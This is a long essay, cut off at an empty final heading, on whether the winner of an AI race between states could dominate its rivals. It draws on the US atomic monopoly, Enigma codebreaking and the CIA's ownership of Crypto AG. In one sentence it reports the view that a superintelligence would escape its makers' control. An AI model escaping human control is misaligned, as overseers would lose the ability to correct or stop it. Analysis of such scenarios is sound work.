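# Could the winner of an AI race dominate its rivals? Monitoring, codebreaking and autonomous weapons

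## What it would take for an AI leader to dominate its rivals

In the AI race, states, chiefly the United States and China, are competing to build the most capable artificial intelligence and use it for military and economic purposes. Private companies do most of the building, while governments fund, buy and regulate the technology. Some officials say that a single country will win. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) quotes the US president, Donald Trump: "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme to develop AI that matches people at most mental work. The proposed model was the Manhattan Project, the wartime effort that built the first atomic bomb.

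The winner's gains are less clear. It might gain the kind of lead Britain had after industrialising first, when it was richer and stronger than France or Prussia for some decades but could not give either of them orders. Or it might become so powerful that no other state could refuse it anything.

### Superiority and domination

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom called the stronger sense of domination a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead, in technology and otherwise, large enough to achieve complete world domination. He was thinking of a project that builds a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. Between states, a decisive strategic advantage is a lead large enough for its holder to impose its will on all rivals. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) uses a stricter definition,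 under which the holder must also be able to sustain its position indefinitely.

The online Effective Altruism (EA) Forum's entry *Decisive strategic advantage* points out that a technology that would have let its owner rule the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today. Dominating rivals may also be much harder than gaining the power to destroy them, because the dominant state must itself be safe from attack.

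Military superiority is a lesser advantage than dominance. A leader with military superiority is likely to win most battles, but a rival may still be able to inflict unacceptable harm.

North Korea shows how different the two can be. The United States spent $954 billion on its military in 2025, about a third of the world total and nearly three times China's estimated $336 billion, according to the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, or SIPRI (2026). North Korea's army has 1.28 million people on active duty, but its equipment is obsolete, it is short of fuel for exercises, and even its frontline units are reportedly malnourished. The best-known conventional reason for not attacking it is its artillery, which can reach the South Korean capital. Officials have spoken of hundreds of thousands of casualties there, but that figure looks badly inflated. *Lost Seoul?* (2025), an article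 in the Texas National Security Review, estimates about 2,600 civilian deaths in Seoul in the most plausible case and about 4,600 in the worst.

An invasion would still be reckless. SIPRI's *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026) estimates that North Korea has possibly assembled around 60 nuclear warheads and holds material for at least 30 more. In 2022 the country adopted a doctrine of using them first if it sees fit. The weakness of its army adds to the danger. If South Korean and US fire destroyed the North's guns as quickly as the *Lost Seoul?* model projects, frontline soldiers might flee, and leaders in Pyongyang would face pressure to use nuclear weapons to stop the war. More conventional superiority would therefore not help the United States dictate to Pyongyang, and it might make a nuclear strike more likely.

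Russia and China have this protection in a much stronger form. Both have a second-strike capability, meaning they can retaliate with nuclear weapons after suffering a first strike. States preserve this capability by hardening some of their weapons and hiding or moving others. Sam Winter-Levy, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, said in an interview with the careers charity 80,000 Hours that the US has an economy about 15 times the size of Russia's and far stronger conventional forces, yet loses its leverage on any issue Russia cares about enough to raise the risk of nuclear escalation.

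So budgets and troop numbers are a poor guide to the balance of power, meaning how the ability to coerce and to resist coercion is distributed among states. AI will probably make the balance harder to judge. Intelligence agencies can count planes and missiles, but they have no comparable way to count AI, and tests of what a model can do are often imprecise. Rendall and colleagues worry that two states could go to war, each believing it had a good chance of winning.

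### From a lead in AI to domination

People who expect an AI leader to dominate tend to run four steps together. Pulled apart, they form a chain:

1. A lead in AI becomes a capability that rivals lack.
2. The capability becomes usable power.
3. Rivals cannot counter it in time.
4. The leader can keep it.

If any link breaks, the leader ends up with something short of domination, although it may be something well worth having.

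To dominate its rivals, an AI leader would have to turn better models into new military capabilities. A model's skill at mathematics or programming gives no military advantage until someone uses it to build, say, a sensor that detects quieter submarines or software that breaks into a defended network. Some of these capabilities may be physically impossible, and others may need years of testing. Still, the leader has a reason for optimism. Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026) observe in *AI and International Security*, a paper from the AI company OpenAI, that models have tended to improve at mathematics, coding, writing and other tasks all at once. If that continues, the country that crosses one important threshold first will probably cross many others first too. Otherwise, a country could have the best models in the world and much the same armed forces as before.

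An AI leader can also fail to use the capability it has. Richard Danzig, a former US Secretary of the Navy whom Pruet and colleagues interviewed, thinks that the military effect of AI depends mostly on how well armed forces absorb it. He compared a force that cannot absorb it to someone sitting before a feast with his jaw wired shut. Factories likewise made limited use of electricity at first, only substituting it for their central source of mechanical power. The US government also has to buy the country's most capable AI from the companies that own it. Patell and Guest mention awards to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI with a ceiling of $200 million, which is very little beside a military budget of $954 billion. Armed forces may also misjudge how well AI works. People often overestimate a technology when it is new, and officers who do so act on its errors. Later they may underestimate it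 and ignore it when it is right. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, an article on AI and nuclear risk, calls these phases "hype periods" and "trust gaps".

Rivals can also adopt countermeasures, which are changes in equipment or conduct that cancel an advantage. These can be far cheaper and cruder than the capability they counter. Winter-Levy and his co-author Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, told 80,000 Hours that a state worried about AI-assisted satellites could hang netting over its roads, build decoy missile launchers or drive the real ones faster. These measures don't require AI as good as the leader's, but they do require time and some idea of what is coming. A rival would have neither if it learned of a new capability only when the attack began.

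Whether the leader can keep its advantage depends in part on lead time, meaning how long the follower needs to reach the point where the leader is now. Suppose the follower is a year behind in AI and a new weapon takes five years to design and build. The follower will match the leader's current AI four years before the leader fields the weapon, and it can spend those years on its own version or on a countermeasure. The same one-year lead matters much more if AI speeds up research itself. Pruet and colleagues imagine AI making undersea sensing advance ten times faster from 2030. By 2040 the field would have made a century of progress at the old pace, and a follower one year behind would be missing what used to be a decade's work.

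A short lead might still be enough if the leader used it at once. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) describes a scenario in which the first state to get far enough ahead makes its temporary lead permanent by forcing every other AI programme to stop, through threats or war. A rival that saw this coming would have a motive for a preventive attack, one meant to stop another state from becoming stronger later. But the rival might also expect to catch up. Patell and Guest think this expectation could keep it from attacking, since it would need reassurance only until the situation changed.

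A single AI could strengthen several links at once. One good enough to invent a new weapon might also plan its production, predict the likely countermeasures and speed up work on its own successor. A sufficiently capable system would strengthen every link, so much of the disagreement about domination is about how capable AI will become.

### What AI might add

The most familiar gain is that AI can process information without pause. Winter-Levy thinks the United States probably already collects more satellite images, intercepted signals and other data than its analysts can digest. Software can go through all of it, compare today's picture of a road with yesterday's, and alert a person when something has moved. It can also put together facts that nobody bothered to protect. Pruet and colleagues distinguish social secrets, such as what a cabinet said about its war plans, from technological secrets,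 such as a trick of physics that makes a weapon work. A good enough AI might infer social secrets from patterns of behaviour and rediscover technological ones from scratch, without spies or stolen blueprints. This can hurt the leader too. Anne Neuberger, a former US cybersecurity official, told Pruet and colleagues that enemies could find American forces from patterns in how they operate.

Codebreaking is a second area, where a single discovery could matter a great deal. Most secure communication on the internet relies on public-key cryptography, which depends on a mathematical problem believed too hard to solve, such as factoring a large number. The owner of a key publishes one half of it and keeps the other half secret. Anyone can use the public half to encrypt a message or check a signature, but decrypting the message or making the signature takes the secret half. A state that could solve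 the underlying problem could work out the secret half from the public one. It could then read messages meant for others and sign false orders or software updates in someone else's name. It could also replace its own codes before anyone else broke them. Discoveries in cryptography can stay secret, at least for a while. The British signals intelligence agency GCHQ discovered public-key cryptography and kept it secret for years before other researchers published it.

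AI could also control autonomous weapons, which, once activated, select and attack targets without further human action. A remotely piloted drone needs a pilot and a radio link, so the number of trained pilots limits the size of the fleet, and an enemy can stop a drone by jamming its link. A drone that finds its own target needs neither. It can also react faster than a person, which helps in combat but is dangerous in a crisis, when leaders may want time to think.

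None of these uses needs a superintelligence. Software can recognise a missile launcher in a photograph or steer a drone after a truck without understanding diplomacy or physics. Pruet and colleagues use the term "spiky AI" for systems with extraordinary abilities in narrow areas, and give cybersecurity as an example. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* deals only with algorithms built for specific tasks, and even those could plausibly help a state track mobile missile launchers and submarines.

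Many forecasts of domination depend on superintelligence, or something close to it. A narrow tool gives its owner an edge in one area, and a rival can often respond there or make up the loss elsewhere. To dominate, a state would need advantages in many fields at once, arriving faster than rivals could respond. In Amadori and colleagues' scenario, AI systems take over AI research, the leader's advantage then grows by itself, and the leader uses the resulting systems to develop new weapons and defences. These include cyberattacks that disable an enemy's ability to retaliate, huge coordinated drone swarms, missile defences that undo nuclear deterrence, and automated factories to build it all. Although the record of narrow systems cannot settle whether such an AI is possible, it can show how hard it is to put a new capability to use and how quickly rivals respond. The owner of a superintelligence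 would have to deal with both.

### Who expects domination and who doubts it

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, thinks a decisive lead is possible. So do Dan Hendrycks and his co-authors, who want to prevent one. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, has written that a temporary lead could become a durable advantage. AI Frontiers' *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* says that a disarming first strike could become realistic by the mid-2030s for a country ahead in AI.

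The political scientist James Fearon doubts that an AI leader could dominate its rivals, as do Winter-Levy and Lalwani. Fearon expects countermeasures to protect nuclear forces even against superintelligence. Many people expect AI to take over a large share of human work without letting any one state prevail over the rest, a view that Amadori and colleagues call the replacement doctrine. Others think that no state would win, because a superintelligence would escape its makers' control. None of the officials and experts whom Pruet and colleagues interviewed expressed confidence in predicting the outcome.

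### Four questions to ask of any technological lead

Earlier leads, and the smaller ones AI has already produced, are stronger evidence than anyone's expectations. The same four questions apply to each.

A state's advantage over its rivals might be a lead time in years, a difference in numbers, or something that no other state can do. There is no settled way to measure it for AI. Pruet and colleagues propose tracking the rate at which a country can run AI models of a given quality, and how long it would need to turn that computing power to national purposes in an emergency.

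Leaders who see an advantage coming can train people to use it, and rivals who see it coming can prepare a countermeasure or strike first. Whether people foresaw past advances also shows how far to trust forecasts about AI. Quantum algorithms for breaking encryption came as a surprise, and so did capable generative AI.

An advantage may let a state win battles, take territory, extract concessions or merely know more than its opponents do. States achieve one of these without the others surprisingly often. For example, a weapon may destroy everything it is aimed at without changing the opposing government's decisions at all.

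Another question is how rivals countered the advantage or how the holder lost it. Rivals may have copied the technology, stolen it or found a countermeasure. Sometimes the holder keeps the technology but loses the advantage because its rivals have moved whatever matters most to them out of reach.

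## The American atomic monopoly, 1945–1949

For four years after it bombed Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August 1945, the United States was the only country with atomic weapons. This monopoly was not enough to dominate the Soviet Union, which in those years brought communist governments to power across Eastern Europe, blockaded West Berlin and built its own bomb.

### A small arsenal

During its monopoly, the United States had a small atomic arsenal. The US Department of Energy's *Declassification of Certain Characteristics of the United States Nuclear Weapon Stockpile* lists 2 weapons for 1945, 9 for 1946, 13 for 1947, 50 for 1948 and 170 for 1949. Gartner's *U.S. strategic nuclear weapons* gives higher figures for every year, including 110 for 1948 and 235 for 1949, but the official count is safer to use. By that count, the 1948 arsenal had less explosive power than one large hydrogen bomb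 of the 1950s.

In April 1947, the United States had 13 atomic bombs, all unassembled, and few people who knew how to put one together, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Early Atomic Air* (2012). President Harry Truman, who had been in office for two years, did not know this until officials briefed him that month. A witness quoted in American Diplomacy's *The Sandia Pioneers* (2002) remembered that he "looked grim and gray". Production had nearly broken down after the war. For a time, technical trouble threatened to close part of the plant at Hanford, in Washington State, that made the plutonium for the bombs' cores.

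Aircraft were scarce too, because only specially modified B-29 bombers could carry the bomb. The wartime programme left 46 of them, and half were out of service by the end of 1946. Battle (2026), in *Atomic Cowboys*, counts 22 in 1947. The Air Force had 32 by the end of that year and, according to Weapons and Warfare, about 60 towards the end of 1948. The force became large only after the monopoly had ended. In April 1950 Strategic Air Command (1950), which ran the long-range bombers, reported that half of its 512 bombers could carry atomic bombs.

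At the start of 1948 only six crews were fully qualified to drop an atomic bomb, and they might well have missed. In a test at Bikini Atoll in 1946, a hand-picked crew flying in perfect weather missed a bright red battleship by nearly half a mile. In January 1949 Strategic Air Command's new commander, Curtis LeMay, ordered a mock attack on an air base near Dayton, Ohio, at night and from combat altitude. The crews missed by about 10,000 feet on average. They knew where Dayton was, but intelligence on the Soviet Union was so thin that the first post-war plan contained no detailed list of targets for the air campaign, according to *The Early War Plans* in Air & Space Forces Magazine.

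Secrecy hid much of this from the Americans themselves. Senator Brien McMahon, the main author of the law that put the bomb under civilian control, complained in a 1949 speech that only a handful of people knew whether the country had five bombs, fifty or five hundred. The Federation of American Scientists' *U.S. Nuclear Stockpile Secrecy* (2010) reprints part of the speech. Military planners had to guess, and when they drew up a plan in 1947 to attack 24 Soviet cities with 34 bombs, they assumed they would have at least 100 in all, although they had only 13 at the time.

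### What the war plans expected

The war plans grew faster than the arsenal. By January 1949 the current plan, Trojan, called for dropping 133 atomic bombs on 70 cities. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, who head the American armed services, approved it even though the Air Force chief admitted that he lacked the means to carry it out.

A committee with two officers from each of the three American services studied what an atomic attack on the Soviet Union would achieve if every bomb reached its target. Its report, *Evaluation of Effect on Soviet War Effort* (Harmon, Rice and colleagues, 1949), estimated that the attack would cut Soviet industrial capacity by 30 to 40 percent and kill as many as 2.7 million people. The committee did not expect the Soviet government to surrender, or even to lose much of its hold on the population. It expected most Soviet citizens to conclude that the propaganda about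 the West had been right, and to fight harder.

Harmon and colleagues also thought the bombs would not stop the Soviet army, which could still advance rapidly into parts of Western Europe, the Middle East and the Far East. It would then weaken as fuel ran out, because the attack would hit oil refineries especially hard. The committee did not expect the bomb to win the war by itself, but still favoured using it early, since the United States had no other way to do serious damage quickly. The Joint Chiefs broadly agreed, though they regarded the predictions about Soviet morale as only informed opinion.

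### Guessing the date of the Soviet bomb

The monopoly's value depended on how long it would last. In June 1945 a group of Manhattan Project scientists led by James Franck warned that Soviet physicists could repeat the American work within a few years. General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, thought they would need at least ten years. The Office of Reports and Estimates (ORE), which became part of the new Central Intelligence Agency in 1947, was responsible for producing an official estimate.

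| Who made the estimate | When | First Soviet bomb |
|---|---|---|
| ORE | October 1946 | Between 1950 and 1953 |
| ORE | December 1947 | Probably not before 1953, almost certainly not before 1951 |
| Air Force director of intelligence | January 1948 | Possibly 1949, more likely 1951 |
| ORE | July 1948 | Mid-1950 at the earliest, most probably mid-1953 |
| ORE | 24 August 1949 | Most probably mid-1953 |

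The Soviet Union tested its first bomb on 29 August 1949, five days after the last of these estimates. The analysts' estimates had become less accurate over three years. In *Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project*, from the summer of 1948, they called mid-1950 the earliest "remotely possible" date. An American aircraft picked up radioactive dust from the test within days, but nobody seems to have told ORE. Three days before Truman announced the Soviet test in September, its analysts issued another paper giving mid-1953 as the most probable date, according to the National Security Archive.

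Steury (2005), in *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb*, attributes much of the error to assumptions about uranium. The United States and Britain had bought up most of the known high-grade ore outside the Soviet Union, and Western governments restricted exports of the equipment needed to process it. Soviet ore was often only 1 or 2 percent uranium, while the best American supplies were 50 percent or more. Analysts treated this shortage as a hard limit on the Soviet programme. The British, using similar reasoning, forecast a Soviet bomb by January 1951. But Soviet engineers were already mining usable deposits in the Urals that Western intelligence didn't know about.

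There was good evidence that the Soviet Union had more uranium ore than analysts assumed. A chemical engineer at a plant in Bitterfeld, in Soviet-occupied Germany, reported that it was shipping 30 tons of very pure calcium a month to the Soviet Union. The United States made 3 to 5 tons a year. Calcium of that purity had no plausible use except making uranium metal, and 30 tons could produce up to 60 tons of uranium. The analysts calculated that the shipments implied two large plutonium reactors, but concluded that the Soviet Union could not be building them because it lacked the ore. Steury suggests that the analysts, as scientists, trusted geological surveys more than reports from informants.

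They also compared the Soviet programme with the American one. They assumed that the Soviet Union had reached the point the United States had reached in December 1942, and would advance from there no faster than the Americans had. But the Soviets knew that a bomb would work, which the Americans had not known, and they had help from German scientists and stolen designs. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at the Los Alamos laboratory, had given them a detailed description of the plutonium bomb, and their first device was nearly a copy of the bomb dropped on Nagasaki.

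Espionage explains only part of the error. Historians usually estimate that it saved the Soviet Union a year or two, so without it the first Soviet test would have come in 1950 or 1951, still well before mid-1953. The bigger mistake was assuming that a determined government could not get around a shortage. Some current estimates of how far China trails the United States in AI rely on a similar bottleneck, the supply of advanced chips, and could be wrong for the same reason.

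### What the monopoly bought

The United States first tried to use the bomb in diplomacy at a meeting of foreign ministers in London in September 1945. The US Secretary of State, James Byrnes, reportedly told his Soviet counterpart, Vyacheslav Molotov, half-jokingly, that he would pull an atomic bomb out of his hip pocket if Molotov didn't stop stalling. Molotov kept stalling, and the conference ended without agreement. The historian David Holloway has argued that the monopoly made Soviet negotiators more stubborn, because Stalin did not want to look frightened.

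The United States also tried to trade its monopoly for international controls. In June 1946 its delegate Bernard Baruch presented a plan to the United Nations under which an international authority would own or control every dangerous stage of atomic work, from the uranium mine onwards. Inspectors would look for cheating, and no country could use its Security Council veto to escape punishment. The United States would give up its bombs, but only once the controls were working. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed before the controls were set up. When the UN's atomic energy commission voted at the end of the year, ten countries supported the American plan, and the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The plan went no further because the Soviet Union could veto it in the Security Council.

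Stalin had clear reasons to refuse the Baruch Plan, which would have halted his programme and opened his country to inspectors while the Americans kept their arsenal until the last stage. Truman could hardly have disarmed first and hoped that the inspections would follow. The two sides did not find a bargain that both could accept, and one may not have existed.

The United States failed more plainly in Eastern Europe. Soviet troops already occupied most of it in 1945, and no American threat got them out. Communists took power in Czechoslovakia in a coup in February 1948, after the Red Army had left and two and a half years into the American monopoly.

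The monopoly did not deter Stalin from blockading Berlin, but its effect on how the crisis ended is harder to judge. In June 1948 the Soviet Union cut the roads, railways and canals to the western half of the city. The United States and Britain supplied it by air, and Truman also sent B-29s to Britain. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Making the H-Bomb*, these were non-nuclear aircraft, so the gesture was partly a bluff. Stalin did not shoot down the transport planes, and he lifted the blockade in May 1949. He may have feared the bomb, or he may simply have seen that the airlift was working and not wanted any kind of war over Berlin.

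The largest possible benefit of the monopoly was deterring a Soviet attack, but nobody can verify that it did. Stuart Symington, the Secretary of the Air Force, who was asking for more bombers at the time, thought that only fear of atomic retaliation kept the Soviet Union from attacking. CIA analysts, who failed to anticipate the Soviet bomb, consistently held that the Soviet Union was unlikely to attack the West anyway, and Steury writes that later research has vindicated them. The bomb did make it easier for the United States to accept weakness in its other forces. The US Army shrank from more than eight million people to under one million between 1945 and mid-1947. In 1948 the services asked for $29 billion for the coming budget, and Battle relates that Truman held them to about half that.

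### The case for preventive war

Some people wanted to use the lead before it disappeared. In early 1946 Groves wrote that a ruthlessly realistic United States would not let any country that was not a firm ally have atomic weapons, and would destroy such a country's ability to make them before it became a threat. The philosopher Bertrand Russell, later a leader of the nuclear disarmament movement, argued in the late 1940s for threatening the Soviet Union with war unless it accepted international control. Winston Churchill, then in opposition, said in October 1948 that the West should press its demands while it alone had the bomb. The mathematician John von Neumann, who had helped design the bomb, favoured an early attack on the Soviet Union.

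Churchill and Russell hoped that threatening the Soviet Union would be enough, whereas von Neumann thought war was coming anyway and preferred to have it soon. All three reasoned that the Soviet Union would get the bomb, that a war between two atomic powers would be far worse than a war in which only one side had the bomb, and that every year of waiting weakened the American position. Anyone who accepted these premises and thought war was likely sooner or later had some reason to prefer it sooner.

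The United States probably could not have won quickly. The Soviet army would have responded to an attack by invading Western Europe, and Harmon and colleagues did not expect the bombs to stop it. Even if the Soviet government had fallen, someone would have had to run the country. James Forrestal, who became the first Secretary of Defense in 1947, noted how hard it was to occupy Germany and Japan and thought a devastated Soviet Union would be harder still. Threatening war would have been easier than fighting one, but if Stalin had defied the threat, Truman would have had to choose between that war and a humiliating retreat.

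There was also a moral objection to preventive war, which seems to have been sincere. The United States had condemned Germany and Japan for wars of aggression and had just tried their leaders for it. There also seemed to be no hurry. In 1948, officials who expected a Soviet bomb in 1953 believed they had five more years, when they had about one. This error made a preventive war less likely, and an accurate forecast might have strengthened Groves's side of the argument.

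The loudest calls for preventive war came after the monopoly had ended. In August 1950, two months into the Korean War, the Secretary of the Navy, Francis Matthews, publicly proposed starting a war to compel peace. The head of the Air War College, Orvil Anderson, said he could destroy the Soviet Union's atomic sites in a week if ordered to. The government disowned Matthews and suspended Anderson, and Truman told the country that preventive war was a weapon of dictators. NSC 68, the April 1950 policy paper that called for a huge military build-up in response to the Soviet bomb, had already rejected the idea, arguing that such a war would be repugnant to many Americans and unlikely to make the Soviet government give in.

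### Why it fell short, and whether an AI leader would too

Historians have offered several reasons why the monopoly did not bring domination. The simplest is that the United States had too few bombs. Battle calls its atomic power before 1950 largely a paper tiger. The shortage explains 1946 and 1947 very well but 1949 less well, since Harmon and colleagues assumed that all the planned bombs would reach their targets and still did not expect surrender. A few thousand bombs might have changed the outcome, but the United States did not have that many until the mid-1950s, when the Soviet Union had bombs of its own.

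An AI leader would face this kind of shortage with manufactured weapons but not with software. Once a company has trained a model, it can make copies almost for free and run as many as its chips allow. An AI that breaks into computer networks could therefore go from one working example to mass use in days. Drones, missile interceptors and submarine sensors still have to be manufactured. A country with the best interceptor design in the world might have very few interceptors, just as the United States had only thirteen atomic bombs in 1947.

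Soviet strength on the ground mattered at least as much. In 1948, by Battle's figures, the Soviet Union had 175 divisions and its Eastern European allies 75, against fewer than 20 for the United States and Western Europe. Many of the Soviet divisions were well below full strength, but the Soviet bloc still had the larger force. Stalin could therefore deter the United States by threatening Western Europe. Russia and China have a stronger deterrent today, because their second-strike capability threatens an AI leader's own cities. The leader would start from a weaker position than Truman's unless it could disable their nuclear forces first.

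Political restraint is the least dependable of the explanations. In May 1948 Truman asked for a war plan that did not use atomic bombs, partly because the public might not permit their use for aggressive purposes. Two months later Forrestal told the Joint Chiefs to ignore the request. The strength of Truman's restraint is hard to judge because he never had the means to dominate the Soviet Union. Restraint also depends on the leader and the method. Truman would have had to kill millions of people. A government that could switch off a rival's air defences and power stations with software, killing few people, might hesitate less.

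American officers also couldn't say what 133 bombs would do to the Soviet government, even though the bomb had already publicly destroyed two cities. The first user of a new AI capability would probably know even less about its effects. That user could not rehearse a large cyberattack on the real target without some risk of revealing it, and a rival that sees how an attack works can often fix the weakness it used. By contrast, knowing about the bomb after Hiroshima did not give the Soviet Union a defence against it. A much more capable AI might reduce the doubt by predicting the effects of an attack, but its owner would have to trust the prediction before acting on it.

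An AI monopoly might also be easier to break by spying than the atomic monopoly was. Soviet spies had a good description of the plutonium bomb by 1945, but the Soviet Union still needed four years to mine the uranium, build the reactors and make the plutonium. A spy who copied the files of a trained AI model would have the finished product, and the spy's government would need only enough chips to run it.

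## Enigma and Crypto AG: what reading other states' messages was worth

A state that breaks another's codes has to hide the fact, because a victim that finds out can change its codes. Historians now know a good deal about two such secrets. In the Second World War, Britain and its allies read many of the messages that Germany enciphered on a machine called Enigma, and the secret lasted until the 1970s. During the Cold War, American and West German intelligence secretly owned Crypto AG, a Swiss company that sold cipher machines to governments, and read its customers' messages. The details came out only in 2020.

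### How the British read Enigma

When an Enigma operator typed a message, each keystroke sent a current through a plugboard and a row of wired wheels, called rotors, and lit up the letter to transmit. The rotors turned as the operator typed, so pressing the same key again could give a different letter. The recipient needed a machine with the same settings, which the Germans normally changed every day. The Germans thought nobody could break Enigma. Wilcox (2006), in *Solving the Enigma*, finds this belief understandable because the machine had about 3 × 10¹¹⁴ ciphering possibilities in theory. The Germans never reached that level of security in practice.

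Codebreakers at Bletchley Park, an estate north-west of London, avoided trying every setting by guessing what part of a message said. They could often do this because a careless operator had sent the same text in an easier cipher. Machines called bombes then searched for rotor settings that could have turned the guessed words into the intercepted letters. Captured documents improved the guesses. In May 1941 the British obtained a code book for weather reports from a German ship, the *München*, and according to CryptoCellar they could then reconstruct the exact text of submarines' weather signals. The Allies called the intelligence from this codebreaking Ultra.

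Decrypts were worth little if they arrived after the events they described. From August 1941 until February 1942, Bletchley read messages in the German navy's main key within 36 hours, according to the Naval Historical Society of Australia. It took longer to read the German army's messages in North Africa. *The influence of ULTRA in the Second World War* (Hinsley, 1992) gives a delay of at least a week until midway through the battle of Gazala, which Britain lost in the early summer of 1942, and about a day from then on.

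### Losing and regaining the Atlantic messages

Britain depended on supplies shipped across the Atlantic, and German submarines, or U-boats, were sinking the merchant ships that carried them. The U-boats reported to headquarters by radio, so once Bletchley broke naval Enigma in June 1941, the British could steer convoys around them. Sinkings fell from 282,000 tons a month from March through June to 120,000 tons a month for the rest of the year. Part of the fall came from Germany moving 21 U-boats, a third of its operational fleet, to the Mediterranean. Hinsley, who worked at Bletchley and later wrote the official history of British wartime intelligence, cites a calculation that codebreaking saved about 350 ships from July to December.

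On 1 February 1942 the German navy gave its Atlantic U-boats a four-rotor Enigma and their own key, and Bletchley lost the ability to read their messages for more than ten months. It had no four-rotor bombes, and Sale's *The Breaking of German Naval Enigma* explains that it had too few three-rotor ones to work through the extra combinations.

Chaisson counts 216 merchant ships sunk off the US East Coast in the first three months of 1942, but that offensive began before the blackout, so the blackout cannot explain all of the year's losses. The autumn is a better test of the blackout's effect. Losses rose steeply when the U-boats returned to the convoy routes. After Bletchley broke the new key in December, losses fell again until the end of February, although Germany had more U-boats at sea.

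The recovery depended on luck and courage. In October 1942 British sailors took code books from a sinking submarine, U-559, and two of them drowned. The books gave the codebreakers new guesses to test on the bombes. They then discovered that U-boats sent their weather reports with the fourth rotor in a neutral position, so that weather ships with older machines could read them. Three-rotor bombes could therefore do most of the codebreaking.

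In March 1943 Bletchley was reading the U-boats' messages, but convoy losses still came close to a level that would have disrupted Britain's supply line if it had continued. There were now so many U-boats that no route avoided them all. The Allies won in the following two months by attacking the U-boats around the convoys, using stronger escorts, better radar and aircraft that could at last cover the middle of the ocean. Hinsley thinks Ultra made this victory far more complete, but says the Allies could not have won without the new equipment.

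### How much Ultra shortened the war

Hinsley thinks that once the United States had joined Britain and the Soviet Union, the Allies would have won the war even without Ultra. Britain had survived with little help from it before Germany invaded the Soviet Union in June 1941, and the Soviets survived the first German offensives apparently without any.

Without Ultra, the Allies would have taken longer to win the war. On Hinsley's account, the German general Erwin Rommel would have taken Egypt in the summer of 1942, delaying the reconquest of the Mediterranean by at least a year. U-boats would have delayed the build-up of forces in Britain, and the Normandy invasion of June 1944 might have had to wait until 1946. The British Academy's *Extract relating to military intelligence work* records a more cautious version of his view, that Ultra certainly saved one year and perhaps two. In Goodman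 and Tassell's *Alternate history*, the historian Michael Goodman gives the consensus as two or three years.

John Ferris, who wrote the authorised history of the British agency GCHQ, told the BBC that Bletchley hastened victory, though not necessarily by as much as people have claimed. He also pointed out, in the BBC's *Bletchley Park's contribution to WW2 'over-rated'*, that Germany was ahead in codebreaking early in the war because British ciphers were so poor. Rommel was still benefiting in the first half of 1942 from messages that the US military attaché in Cairo sent home in a cipher the Germans could read.

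Another weakness of the longer estimates, which Hinsley admits, is that they assume much else would have happened as before without Ultra. The Allies might have chosen a different strategy, and the Soviet army might have reached Germany's western border by itself. The United States also had atomic bombs by August 1945 and could have used them on Germany if it was still fighting. An estimate of one year is therefore easier to defend than one of three, though even one year would matter a great deal given how many people were dying in 1945.

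### The company that spies owned

Boris Hagelin, a Russian-born Swedish inventor, made his fortune from a small cipher machine that the US Army used in the Second World War. In the early 1950s he moved his business to Switzerland and developed a much stronger machine, which alarmed the Americans. They had already lost access to Soviet messages in 1948, when the Soviet Union changed its cipher systems. The Soviet Union also gave the new systems to North Korea, and the Crypto Museum's *Operation RUBICON* says that the United States could not read North Korean messages during the Korean War. If Hagelin sold strong machines to everyone, the United States might lose access to the rest of the world's messages as well.

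Hagelin agreed in 1951 to sell his best models only to countries the United States approved of. Miller (2020) describes what followed in *'The intelligence coup of the century'*, an article based on the CIA's classified history of the operation. In 1967 Hagelin's company, Crypto AG, released an electronic machine whose workings the US National Security Agency (NSA) had designed. Three years later the CIA and West Germany's foreign intelligence service, the BND, bought the company for about $5.75 million, using a law firm in Liechtenstein to hide their names. The BND sold its half to the CIA in the early 1990s, and the CIA continued the operation until 2018.

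An electronic cipher machine mixes a message with a long stream of characters that look random. In the rigged models, the stream repeated soon enough for the NSA to find the pattern, sometimes in seconds instead of months. The owners wanted flaws that the usual statistical tests would miss and that the company could blame on human error if anyone noticed. Some of the company's engineers noticed. In 1977 it fired one of them, Peter Frutiger, who had apparently fixed Syria's machines, after the NSA complained that it could no longer read Syrian diplomatic messages.

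More than 120 countries bought Crypto AG's machines over the years. At times, including in the 1980s, about 40 percent of the foreign government messages that the NSA decoded had been encrypted on them.

| When | Whose messages | How the United States used them |
|---|---|---|
| 1978 | Egypt's, during the Camp David peace talks with Israel | Followed what President Anwar Sadat was telling Cairo |
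| 1979–81 | Iran's and Algeria's, while Iran held 52 Americans hostage | Answered about 85 percent of President Jimmy Carter's questions about Iranian reactions |
| 1980s | Iran's, during its war with Iraq | Intercepted more than 19,000 and reported on subjects such as Iran's links to terrorism |
| 1982 | Argentina's, during the Falklands War | Passed intelligence to Britain |
| 1986 | Libya's, about the bombing of a West Berlin disco | Cited them publicly to justify air strikes |
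| 1989 | The Vatican's, from its embassy in Panama | Learned that the Panamanian leader Manuel Noriega was hiding there |

This is a remarkable return on $5.75 million, but the table shows what the Americans could read more clearly than how it influenced events. The CIA history gives few details of how officials used the messages, and the CIA had every reason to praise the operation. We can't tell from the history whether the Camp David agreement would have been different without the intercepts. Iran kept its hostages for 444 days even though the Americans were reading its messages.

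The Soviet Union and China never bought Crypto AG's machines because they suspected the company's Western ties. American analysts learned something about both countries from what other governments wrote after dealing with them. But the operation told the United States far more about countries it could already outspend and outfight than about its main rivals.

### Using the secret without losing it

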